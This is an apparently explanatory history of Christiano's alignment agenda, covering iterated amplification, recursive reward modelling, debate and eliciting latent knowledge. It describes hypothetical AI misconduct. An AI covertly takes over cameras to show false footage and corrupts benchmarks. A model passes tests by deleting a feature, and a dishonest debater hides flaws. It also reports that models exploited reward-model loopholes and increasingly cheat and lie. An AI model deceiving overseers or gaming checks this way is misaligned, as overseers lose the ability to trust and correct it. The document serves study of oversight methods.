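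Readers often looked for a single turning point in Christiano's thinking. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked what had changed by 2020, given that people had been raising the translation example since about 2016. Christiano replied that he had always been able to tell a story about how the scheme might fail, except perhaps while writing the ALBA essay. He said his views had stopped changing so quickly in large part because he moved into applied work in 2016. He also denied that he was returning to theory because he now thought the algorithms weren't ready; he had left theory for a while to help get applied work going.

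Wei Dai noticed that Christiano had written in *Inaccessible information* that he was not becoming more pessimistic about iterated amplification, yet had proposed a new algorithm a month later. Christiano said that the essay covered the same hard cases he had described a year and a half earlier, and that he had meant it to explain his views rather than announce a change in them. He had spent that time working through examples until he was sure what an overseer needed to know, then catching up on the writing.

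So the critics probably didn't cause the change, though some of them had identified the problem Christiano went on to study. He told Yudkowsky in 2018 that his approach depended on informed oversight, and the essays of 2019 and 2020 are mostly about whether an overseer can have the information she needs. Wei Dai's point about lost skills leads to the same problem. Yudkowsky's calculations about sampling and his argument about exact copies are not among the reasons Christiano gave for moving on.

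### Failure stories

Christiano set out those reasons in March 2021 to illustrate how he worked. He alternated between thinking of an alignment algorithm and telling a plausible story about how it could lead to egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejected an algorithm if he could tell any such story, even an unlikely one, without contradicting something he knew about the world, or if the algorithm couldn't compete with unaligned systems. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that survived this test at 25 to 50%, and hoped that if he didn't, he would at least identify a simple case in which alignment looked impossible.

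To show how ordinary human feedback could fail, he imagined an AI that predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, while people rate the predicted videos. The AI, which understands the world better than the raters do, finds a plan that covertly gains control of the cameras and makes them show reassuring but false footage. This footage scores better than footage of any real outcome. In one version, the AI is designing a computing cluster and corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

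Iterated amplification was supposed to prevent this by giving the raters assistants. In Christiano's story of how it could fail, an AI learns physics by searching through an enormous number of possible models and keeping a good one. That model can work out things no camera shows, such as which program a computer across town is running. The trained AI can't repeat the search for each question or store all the intermediate results, so nobody can divide the search into pieces for the assistants to check.

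A tree of assistants learning a language from a billion sentences would have the same problem. It could repeatedly split the sentences in half, count patterns in each part and combine the counts. Someone who later asked why the system translates a phrase the way it does would need those counts, but there are too many to store and recomputing them takes too long. The overseer has to either trust a model she can't check or give it up and lose to competitors who use it. If she trusts it, the AI can base its plans on events that only it can see.

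Christiano tried to fix this with imitative generalisation, which searches only for models that people can understand. In his deliberately exotic counterexample, an AI describes the world as atoms and has a shortcut for reading the data it must predict directly from them. Explaining how atoms make up people or cameras would lengthen the description without improving the predictions, so the method leaves it out, and the overseer never learns what she wanted to know. Christiano noticed that the counterexample was inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer itself. He concluded that the problem would still arise with any model built from concepts simpler than human ones and foreign to them.

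Shah found the method hard to copy because he saw no clear rule for when a story has enough detail. Christiano agreed that this took judgement. Wei Dai asked why Christiano wasn't more pessimistic given the history of cryptography, where systems with security proofs have turned out to be breakable. Christiano replied that, in his experience, theorists can usually describe the attacks in advance and the people building the systems don't care enough. He also thought alignment might differ from cryptography, since it is more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

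In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure, because he considered it the default result of training a powerful system. Christiano reworded the passage but kept his view. He estimated that his hopes for new alignment methods removed perhaps 25 to 50% of the total risk, and said that most of their disagreement was about other things. He thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that people could get by with improvised measures until early AI systems had changed the situation.

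Despite this optimism, Christiano rejected amplification because he wanted an algorithm that would work in the worst case. He didn't know whether or when the failures he described would happen, and he thought there was perhaps an even chance that only experiments would matter. Someone content with a method that would probably work for the next few generations of AI could have read the same essay and kept working on amplification. Amplification and imitative generalisation had failed in a similar way, because the model could know what happened off camera when the overseer couldn't find out. At ARC he made that failure the subject of his next proposal, eliciting latent knowledge, and kept the same cycle of proposing algorithms and looking for stories of how they could fail, as *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* points out.

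## Explainers that restated the blog posts

Christiano published most of these ideas as blog posts and revised them in replies to readers, so readers had to piece together his current views from hundreds of posts and comments. In 2018 he put some of the essays in order, but newcomers still found them difficult, and several other people wrote their own accounts.

### Turning the posts into one scheme

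Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarised the scheme in a guest post on Christiano's blog in early 2018. The usual abbreviation, IDA, comes from her name for it, "iterated distillation and amplification." The title of Christiano's own sequence leaves out "distillation."

Cotra presented the scheme as a way to avoid the trade-off between training on reward and training by imitation, which is safer but more limited. In her example, a human personal assistant has one copy of a model schedule team meetings, another handle the lunch order and a third work on the client's budget.

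The LessWrong user habryka (2018) recommended Ajeya Cotra's account as "very understandable" on 5 March in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. Eleven days later Yudkowsky wrote his critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, in which he named Cotra's post and Christiano's ALBA essay as the descriptions he was working from.

In her version, she mistakenly assumed that the first model would already be nearly as capable as a person. Christiano indicated in a discussion that this was misleading and that he would probably correct it. A reader who checked later found the wording unchanged, even in the copy Christiano had included in his own sequence.

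Cotra also compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, as Christiano had done the year before. The comparison is easy to remember but covers only how a model becomes more capable. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu listed as a common misconception the idea that the agenda is only a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's, with no inspection of the model's reasoning.

The accounts differ on how long a person has to stay involved. Cotra described amplification as an interactive process directed by people. Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, expected AI systems to take over both steps eventually, because developers who kept people in the loop would lose to competitors. Christiano had written in 2018 that the human wasn't essential, and that the process might well start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead. So although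 the first H in HCH stands for "humans," Zhu told readers to picture a corrigible assistant in each position of the tree.

### Separating imitation from approval

One reader of Cotra's post thought IDA was safe if each new model imitated the group and unsafe if it tried to earn the group's reward, and he asked for separate names for the two designs. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls them imitative amplification and approval-based amplification. Five of its 11 proposals are versions of amplification.

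He judges each proposal on four questions. The first two are whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective (outer alignment) and whether training would produce such a model (inner alignment). The other two, both about competitiveness, are whether a careful team could train the system without losing its lead and whether the finished system would do the work people want from advanced AI. Christiano had usually treated competitiveness as a single requirement.

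Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for a person answering a question with access to a model *M*. Imitative amplification trains *M* to match Amp(*M*), so it settles when

*M* = Amp(*M*)

This is the circular definition of HCH written as an equation. Hubinger adds that training reaches this point only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time.

Approval-based amplification trains *M* to produce whatever Amp(*M*) would rate most highly. In general, its limit is not HCH but a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained for the approval of a person who consults an older model, which was trained the same way. Arguments that HCH is safe because it contains only people therefore don't apply. Hubinger notes one exception that does lead to HCH, where a person scores each answer by its distance from what she would have said before seeing it.

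Most explainers introduced the scheme through HCH, which is the limit of the version Christiano liked less. He told Nguyen that he preferred to distil by maximising the overseer's approval.

Hubinger also saw a case for approval, because people may recognise good ideas that they couldn't have produced, and a model trained on approval can offer them. It can also offer ideas that sound compelling but turn out to be useless. If that takes years to discover, approval will look better in the meantime than it is. He warned that he was analysing his own versions of the proposals, which their inventors might not endorse.

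### What Christiano corrected

Christiano read two of the accounts closely. He asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts of the FAQ, then endorsed the final version. Nguyen, who had no background in machine learning, spent about four weeks on the other account during a 2019 summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nguyen published it a year later with its errors uncorrected and Christiano's comments inserted where he had made them.

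| Nguyen's draft | Christiano's comment |
|---|---|
| IDA is a safe version of self-play, the method AlphaGo Zero used | It has no particular connection to self-play; he wanted to compete with deep learning in general |
| IDA should prevent catastrophic mistakes | It should prevent only intentional catastrophic actions |
| The rounds could take anything from seconds to millennia | They run alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long |
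| Ideally, one system improves itself until it is the strongest possible | Developers would probably train many narrower systems, each as good as direct use of machine learning could make it |

Christiano proposed a training method that developers could use for every model they build, and the results would look much like the models they would have built anyway. A reader who came away from the draft expecting a single machine that improves itself without limit would have had a quite different proposal in mind.

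The LessWrong moderator who featured the post found it more useful than a version without errors, since the contrast helped locate the right idea. But Christiano reviewed only the first third to half, and Nguyen warned readers about the rest, which covers reliability amplification, security amplification and ascription universality. Those sections probably contain similar mistakes, given how much Christiano corrected in the part he read.

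### Corrigibility in three wordings

The explanations of corrigibility show what a restatement can add and what it can leave out. In 2017 Christiano defined the idea by listing things he wanted an AI to help him do:

- find out whether he had built the right AI, and correct any mistakes
- stay informed about its behaviour and avoid unpleasant surprises
- make better decisions and clarify his preferences
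- acquire resources and keep effective control of them
- make sure that his AI systems went on doing all of this

Zhu's FAQ condenses this to "alignment + extreme caution about whether it's aligned and cautious enough." Unlike the list, the shorter version gives a reason why corrigibility might be stable. A very cautious agent wants to know how it might be going wrong, and it becomes more cautious as it learns more about this.

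The condensed version, however, leaves out whether people stay in charge, which is the subject of two of the five items, on correcting the AI and on controlling resources. An agent could worry constantly about being helpful while its owner gradually lost control of everything. The five items are also easier to test. Researchers can check whether a model hides information from its user, but establishing that a model is cautious enough about its own caution is much harder.

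Nguyen returned the focus to power, describing a corrigible agent as one that always leaves people in power, even when taking it away would serve their long-term goals. Nguyen's example was an AI that pursues a person's long-term values so effectively that it disempowers her in the short term. Christiano had called such an AI aligned but not corrigible. Nguyen concluded that every corrigible agent is aligned, but that some aligned agents are not corrigible.

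Christiano replied that he didn't think this was true, "though I may well have said it." The relation he cared about was that an aligned agent will try to be corrigible if its user wants it to be. If corrigibility is easy, the agent will probably succeed, and he thought that would be enough for a good outcome. A commenter pointed out that a user might not want corrigibility, for example if they trust the assistant to act alone on its best guesses. Such a user might even want it to resist correction so that other people can predict its behaviour. An aligned assistant would then not be corrigible.

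Nguyen also suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky meant different things by the "simple core" of corrigibility. In Nguyen's reading, Yudkowsky was looking for something short enough to write down and verify, whereas Christiano meant something a model could easily learn in training. Readers of the FAQ could miss the difference, because Zhu uses the phrase without explaining what kind of simplicity he means. Yudkowsky's reply to the FAQ does address learning from labelled examples, so the misunderstanding was only partial.

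Nguyen described a way corrigibility could be unstable that Zhu's argument about caution leaves out. An agent that maximizes approval may earn more of it by working faster and slightly sloppily. It then has a reason to become a little less careful each time.

### Indexes, overviews and reading lists

Issa Rice compiled indexes instead. In 2018 he published one list of the discussions between Christiano and Wei Dai and another of those between Christiano and Yudkowsky. These were useful because no single essay summarised the comment threads where much of the argument had taken place. Rice's wiki page on iterated amplification lists the agenda's vocabulary, with separate entries for "weak HCH," "strong HCH" and plain "HCH." Zhu had warned that most people used the plain term for the weak version while Christiano meant the strong one, a confusion that a list of terms can't settle.

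Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* gave IDA more space than most other approaches because he considered it "notoriously hard" to explain. He wrote the overview as an intern at DeepMind, after a few months of trying to enter the field, and ran it past about 20 people. He motivated IDA by asking whether developers can reach any level of ability using only narrow techniques such as imitation, and how people can check systems far more capable than themselves. He also warned that some people used the name loosely for any method that breaks a problem down recursively and keeps each step aligned, which makes it hard to count who adopted Christiano's proposal. Nanda later marked the document as partly abandoned and "extremely out of date."

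Other people turned these texts into teaching material. Richard Ngo posted a reading list of Christiano's work in August 2020, and an introductory "AIS 101" text on task decomposition linked to Nguyen's account in July 2023. Most posts that link to Zhu's FAQ are overviews, annual reviews or discussions, so many readers of the explainers came to them through other explainers.

ARC's more recent work has attracted fewer outside accounts. The yearly "shallow review" of alignment research summarises it in a short entry, *Heuristic explanations*, which estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on it. The entry names four researchers, not including Christiano, who had gone to work for the government. Its critiques field is empty, but its list of outputs includes an article called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

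In 2026 a participant in a research fellowship explained ARC's plan to compete with random sampling by comparing a neural network to a four-digit combination lock. Someone who wants to know how likely the lock is to open can try combinations at random. If an X-ray of the mechanism shows that the first digit must be 8, only 1,000 of the 10,000 combinations are left to try. The explainer also shows why rare events make sampling expensive. Suppose that one combination opens the lock, so that the true probability *p* is 1/10,000. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of *p*². Trying *N* random combinations gives an average squared error of

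*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

and this is smaller than *p*² only when *N* reaches about 10,000. The lazy guess is hard to beat, even though it contains no information about the lock.

The comparison makes the goal much easier to understand than ARC's notation does. But it blurs the main distinction, because a person who tries the remaining 1,000 combinations is still testing cases. ARC wants an estimate deduced from the structure alone, as the explainer says later.

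### Whether explaining an idea spread it

There is some direct evidence that the explainers influenced people. One reader of Zhu's FAQ called it a major factor in their decision to work on Christiano's agenda. In late 2018, a researcher behind DeepMind's recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help people judge further agents, said that Cotra's post and the amplification paper were the clearest accounts of Christiano's plan.

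If explanation were what mattered most, the proposals that others explained should have done better than the rest. The record is mixed:

| Proposal | Explanation by other people | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Several full accounts from 2018 to 2020 | Other groups took it up, starting with Ought |
| Approval-directed agents | Short passages in accounts of amplification | Carried on by researchers at Google DeepMind |
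| Imitative generalisation | A full restatement in 2021 | Lapsed |
| Reliability and security amplification | Explained with examples in one long account | Lapsed |
| Ascription universality | Explained in the same account, and separately by another reader | Lapsed |
| Meta-execution | Named in the same account but left unexplained | Lapsed |

The most thoroughly explained proposal spread the furthest, but Beth Barnes's clear restatement of imitative generalisation led to no full experiment, and Nguyen's examples didn't revive reliability or security amplification. Approval direction was taken up without an explainer. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind cited Christiano's 2014 essay itself, which was easy to follow. The table can't establish much about whether explainers helped proposals spread, because it has so few cases and "explained" covers anything from a paragraph to a long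 document.

Interest in amplification also came before the explainers. Cotra's post mentioned that Ought was already gathering evidence on the scheme's assumptions, so the best-known outside project didn't depend on her account. OpenAI also announced amplification experiments in 2018 that other researchers could build on, and none of the lapsed schemes had anything comparable. Christiano thought that DeepMind's researchers had arrived at recursive reward modelling mostly independently, and he expected people to train models in this general way whether or not they read him.

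People chose to explain ideas that Christiano was promoting and that others were already asking about. Nguyen left out meta-execution, which he came to think couldn't work on its own. The explainers probably helped some people understand and join work that was already under way, but there is little sign that they could start work on a proposal that nobody had yet found a way to test.

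## Task decomposition and debate in other hands

Other researchers could test amplification straight away by splitting a hard task into parts and seeing whether people could do or judge the parts when the whole was too much for them. Ought tried this with human volunteers, a group at DeepMind adapted it to judge AI agents, and OpenAI used it to summarise novels. Christiano also helped propose a competitive version called debate, which researchers are still developing in 2026.

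### Ought's experiments with volunteers

Pace's *Ought* describes the organisation as a non-profit focused on factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and calls a program that describes the splitting a "recipe".

Because the parts are "mostly independent", a person at the bottom of Christiano's tree sees one small question and little of its context, and Yudkowsky doubted that people could discover anything hard that way. Researchers could test this without a powerful AI system by having volunteers stand in for the copies of the model. By January 2020 Ought was reporting on the factored evaluation of arguments, in which people judge small parts of an argument to decide whether it holds up. In a related project that year, people tried to solve maths problems in relay, each picking up where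 the last one had stopped.

Ought's experiments didn't settle how far natural tasks can be split. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) still called this an open question and cited Ought. By then Ought was turning from volunteers to language models. Its later argument for supervising a model's steps grew out of the same idea, since people can supervise the steps only if the work has been divided into steps they understand. Elicit, its language-model research assistant, became a separate company in 2023. Factored cognition therefore lasted as a way of designing software, but nobody had shown that many small pieces of human judgement can be combined to match an expert's.

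### Recursive reward modelling

Training on human ratings works as long as people can tell a good result from a bad one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, most of them at DeepMind, listed cases where they can't, such as machine code, a large corporate network, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear. They proposed using each trained agent to help people judge the next:

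1. Train agent *A₁* on a task that a person can judge unaided. A reward model learns her ratings, and the agent learns to score well on it.
2. Train *A₂* on a harder task. *A₁* helps the person judge the results, for example by summarising them or checking one aspect.
3. Continue, with each agent *Aₖ₋₁* helping to judge *Aₖ*.

Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person days, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can first train the assistants on ordinary ratings.

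The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noted that this fails when an agent answers a hard question with only "yes," because checking the answer takes as much work as answering the question. They thought the assumption would hold again if the agent also had to explain its answer, because the judge could then check the explanation.

Amplification in its 2018 form requires more of the person than recursive reward modelling does. Leike and colleagues illustrate it with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert asks how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops store them. With invented answers of 6 million people, two pineapples and two weeks, she gets about 460,000. The model learns to imitate her working, including the sub-questions. In recursive reward modelling, the person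 only has to rate the result, with her assistants' help, and the agent can use any method it finds to reach it.

This difference trades some safety for competitiveness. Leike and colleagues thought that agents trained to imitate expert reasoning would be easier to understand and trust, but might not be economically competitive. They left people the option of rating an agent's reasoning as well as its results, but admitted that this might be hard if nobody could interpret the agent. An agent trained on results alone still has an incentive to produce work that merely looks good, and the assistants are the only safeguard against this.

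The assistants also have to check every aspect of the novel, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for gaps in it. They left open whether one agent's mistakes would grow when that agent helped train the next.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" sets out a research direction without testing the recursion, but it includes a cautionary result from earlier work on Atari games. Researchers had trained an agent against a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The agent's predicted score rose while its real score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the model. This happened with a single layer of judging. Continuing to collect human feedback during training reduces the problem, and a recursive scheme would require this at every layer.

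### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI carried out the largest early test on a task that people care about. Christiano and Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, managed the team. Wu and colleagues wanted to train a model to summarise novels without asking anyone to read one first. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time.

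A program cuts each book into sections by a fixed rule, the model summarises each section, and the program joins several summaries as the input for the next round. Each round shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of eight, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 12,500, then about 1,560, then about 195.

At every level the model summarises the passage it is given. Paid labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. Labellers judged each summary only against its immediate input, so at the higher levels they read the model's own earlier summaries instead of the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the data without splitting the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Comparing two summaries took a third as long as writing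 one.

The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the summaries by the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

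Splitting a book into passages causes some of the faults. Someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter, and a resentment may grow through details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Errors also accumulate, and summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level. Training on the whole tree of tasks did no better than training on its first branch, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

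Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, and say it also counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are there to help the judge. They left out distillation, so no model learned to summarise a book in one pass, which would have required reading the whole book at once. A program did the splitting, so the study doesn't test whether people can split hard tasks. It is good evidence that splitting saves a lot of human labour. But because any patient reader can do the task alone, it is only weak evidence that splitting can take a system beyond its teachers, which was the reason for amplification.

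### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei say in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that they found the debate method while trying to understand amplification better. Two copies of a model each propose an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and each copy is trained to win.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters follow only the point on which they still disagree, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

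A counting problem shows why such a short exchange can be powerful. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. She has to split that range too, and one of the new figures must again be wrong. After about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 rounds.

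Irving and colleagues compared debate to computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone, and more if someone proposes an answer that she can check. By judging a debate between perfect players, she can in principle settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They stressed that this was only an analogy, since real models can't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

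Amplification and debate cover a similar range of problems, but amplification searches the tree of sub-questions while debate follows one path through it. Amplification relies on a person to think of the right sub-question. When there are too many possible sub-questions for a person to find the important one, debate helps by having an opponent look for it. Irving and Christiano believed the two methods would probably both work or both fail.

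Their experiment used images of handwritten digits and had no human participants. They trained a small network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two search programs could see the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The first argued for the true digit and the second for a false one. In the stricter version, the second program had to commit to one false digit in advance, and the first got credit for an image only if it won against all nine possible false digits.

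| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, with random pixels | Honest player wins if the liar can change its story | Honest player wins if the liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate made a weak judge much more accurate, mostly because the lying debater had to stick to one answer. But the debaters revealed pixels, which can't be false the way sentences can. Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and wrote that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous."

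### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Later work found that a dishonest debater can answer an easy question by breaking it into sub-claims so difficult that nobody can tell which one is false. Her opponent may know that the argument has a flaw but be unable to point to it. Beth Barnes described these obfuscated arguments in 2020, after they had come up without any prompting in debate experiments. She and Christiano had already worked out a repair called cross-examination. As Hubinger describes it, one debater may question a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate, so neither can quietly change what an earlier statement meant. This doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reveal it when questioned.

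One solution was to stop splitting the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest player can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially more. The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which for a large program means documenting why every part works.

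Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought the splitting back with different roles for the two players:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until a person can judge it.

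Suppose Alice has written a program with 100 parts, one of which contains a bug that neither player can locate. Under the old rules, Bob had to name the faulty part and would usually guess wrong. Now he can give each part a 99% chance of being correct. Each estimate is reasonable, so Alice can't find one to attack. But if the parts are independent, his estimates imply that the whole program has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of working, so Bob wins without finding the bug.

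Bob could do the same to an honest Alice whose program has no bugs. Her argument fails if it needs all 100 parts to hold, because slight doubts about each part add up to a large doubt about the whole. She does better with an argument that survives some doubt, such as 100 tests of which any 80 would be convincing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not greatly affect the truth of the main claim.

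They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover who uses about as much computation, whether or not the prover's argument is stable. The method therefore errs on the safe side, rejecting some true claims. That could be a serious drawback in subjects like mathematics, where long proofs depend on every step. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

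### From theorem to safety case

Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the institute, asks what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a method. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and would have to establish four claims:

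- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It doesn't become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theorems about debate bear mainly on the second claim, and they assume a human judge who answers small questions correctly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily real judges could be swayed. Language models debated four detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, including logical fallacies or leaning on the first facts the judge had heard. There were 68 debates, including the unaltered versions.

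The 369 participants each read one debate and chose a suspect, earning an extra 50 cents if they were correct. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Two features of the design limit what this result shows. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so the figure describes tricks that had already shown promise. More importantly, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out padding or fallacies, and debate relies on that reply. The study shows that style alone can sway lay judges, which would matter if training rewarded it, but it doesn't measure how well a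 trained opponent could undo the effect.

Most other tests have also used language models as judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in these tests that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. A weaker model judging a stronger one is a convenient stand-in for a person judging a superhuman system, but the weaker model may miss different things than a person would.

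*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules and tell the truth can still make unwanted disclosures through the transcript. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers a debater who wants to prove a claim without revealing the evidence for it. If the honest opponent needs only limited computing power, the debate is equivalent to a single prover trying to convince a judge, so a proven limit on how well a single prover can hide evidence also applies to debate.

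Much of the work on theory has moved with Irving from one employer to the next. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he announced that he was leaving the institute to start a non-profit, Resolution. By August 2026 it had raised $160 million and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It plans to combine theory with automated alignment research, so debate is only one approach it might pursue. But his co-authors on prover-estimator debate work at Google DeepMind and two American universities, so debate no longer depends on the people who proposed it.

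### Are reasoning models a form of amplification?

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. In a common form of training, the model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks each result, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. Some developers also train faster models on the written reasoning of slower ones. These methods resemble iterated amplification. Longer reasoning makes the model stronger, much as search did for AlphaGo Zero, and training then builds some of that strength into the model.

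The comparison is fair under Christiano's broad 2018 description of amplification. His main candidate was splitting a task among copies of an agent, but he allowed other ways of making the agent more capable.

But he attached conditions. Amplification and distillation both had to preserve alignment, and the stronger system had to be able to supervise the one it was training. Reasoning models are usually trained without either condition in view:

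| | Iterated amplification | Training a reasoning model on checkable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | A person consulting copies of the model | The model working for longer |
| Which answers the model learns from | Those the person and the copies reach together | Those that pass an automatic check |
| Need for known answers or tests | None | Essential |
| What should carry over from round to round | The person's judgement of what she wants | Nothing beyond success on the check |

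The last row matters most. Suppose a model has to fix a program and passes every test by deleting the feature that caused the failures. A person with assistants would reject that because she knows what the program is for, but an automatic check covers only what its designers thought to include. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that automatic checks reduce the reliance on human judgement, but that an incomplete one may accept work that fails the intended task.

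The missing overseer need not be human, since Christiano was willing to start from a simple core of reasoning that accepts correction. But any substitute has to be able to judge cases that nobody foresaw, which a set of tests can't do, and people need a reason to trust its judgement.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises Christiano's view that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. One would expect this behaviour from the second column of the table, but it doesn't show that the first column would avoid it. The 2018 experiments involved no human values to preserve, and an overseer with assistants still has blind spots that a model trained on her ratings could exploit.

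Developers come closer to Christiano's idea when they use one model to grade another on tasks that no program can check. This resembles recursive reward modelling if people trained the grader on work they could judge themselves and still check its grades. If the grader learned its standards only from other models, it is unclear whose judgement its grades reflect.

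## Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 to 2022

At ARC, Christiano first worked on the gap that amplification had left between what a model knows and what its overseer can find out. He wrote about it with Mark Xu, also of ARC, and Ajeya Cotra, who had earlier written the popular account of iterated amplification. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when a human would believe something else. Researchers usually call the problem ELK. The three gave much of the credit for it to MIRI's researchers, who had worked on a very similar problem long before.

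### The diamond in the vault

The main example resembles Christiano's earlier story of falsified camera footage, but is set in a vault that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
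2. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

The owner can't follow most of these plans, but she can see whether the diamond appears to be on its pedestal at the end of the video. However, some plans produce a good video without protecting the diamond. A plan might swap it for a fake, or let a thief put up a screen that shows the camera an undisturbed room. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too, so she would have to keep improving the cameras as her own security system found new ways to fool them.

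The predictor, however, could hardly predict that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the theft unless something inside it represented the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

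The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, its attempts at tampering are clumsy, and people can tell what happened. The reporter learns to match people's answers, and its designers hope it will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

At least two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

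| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

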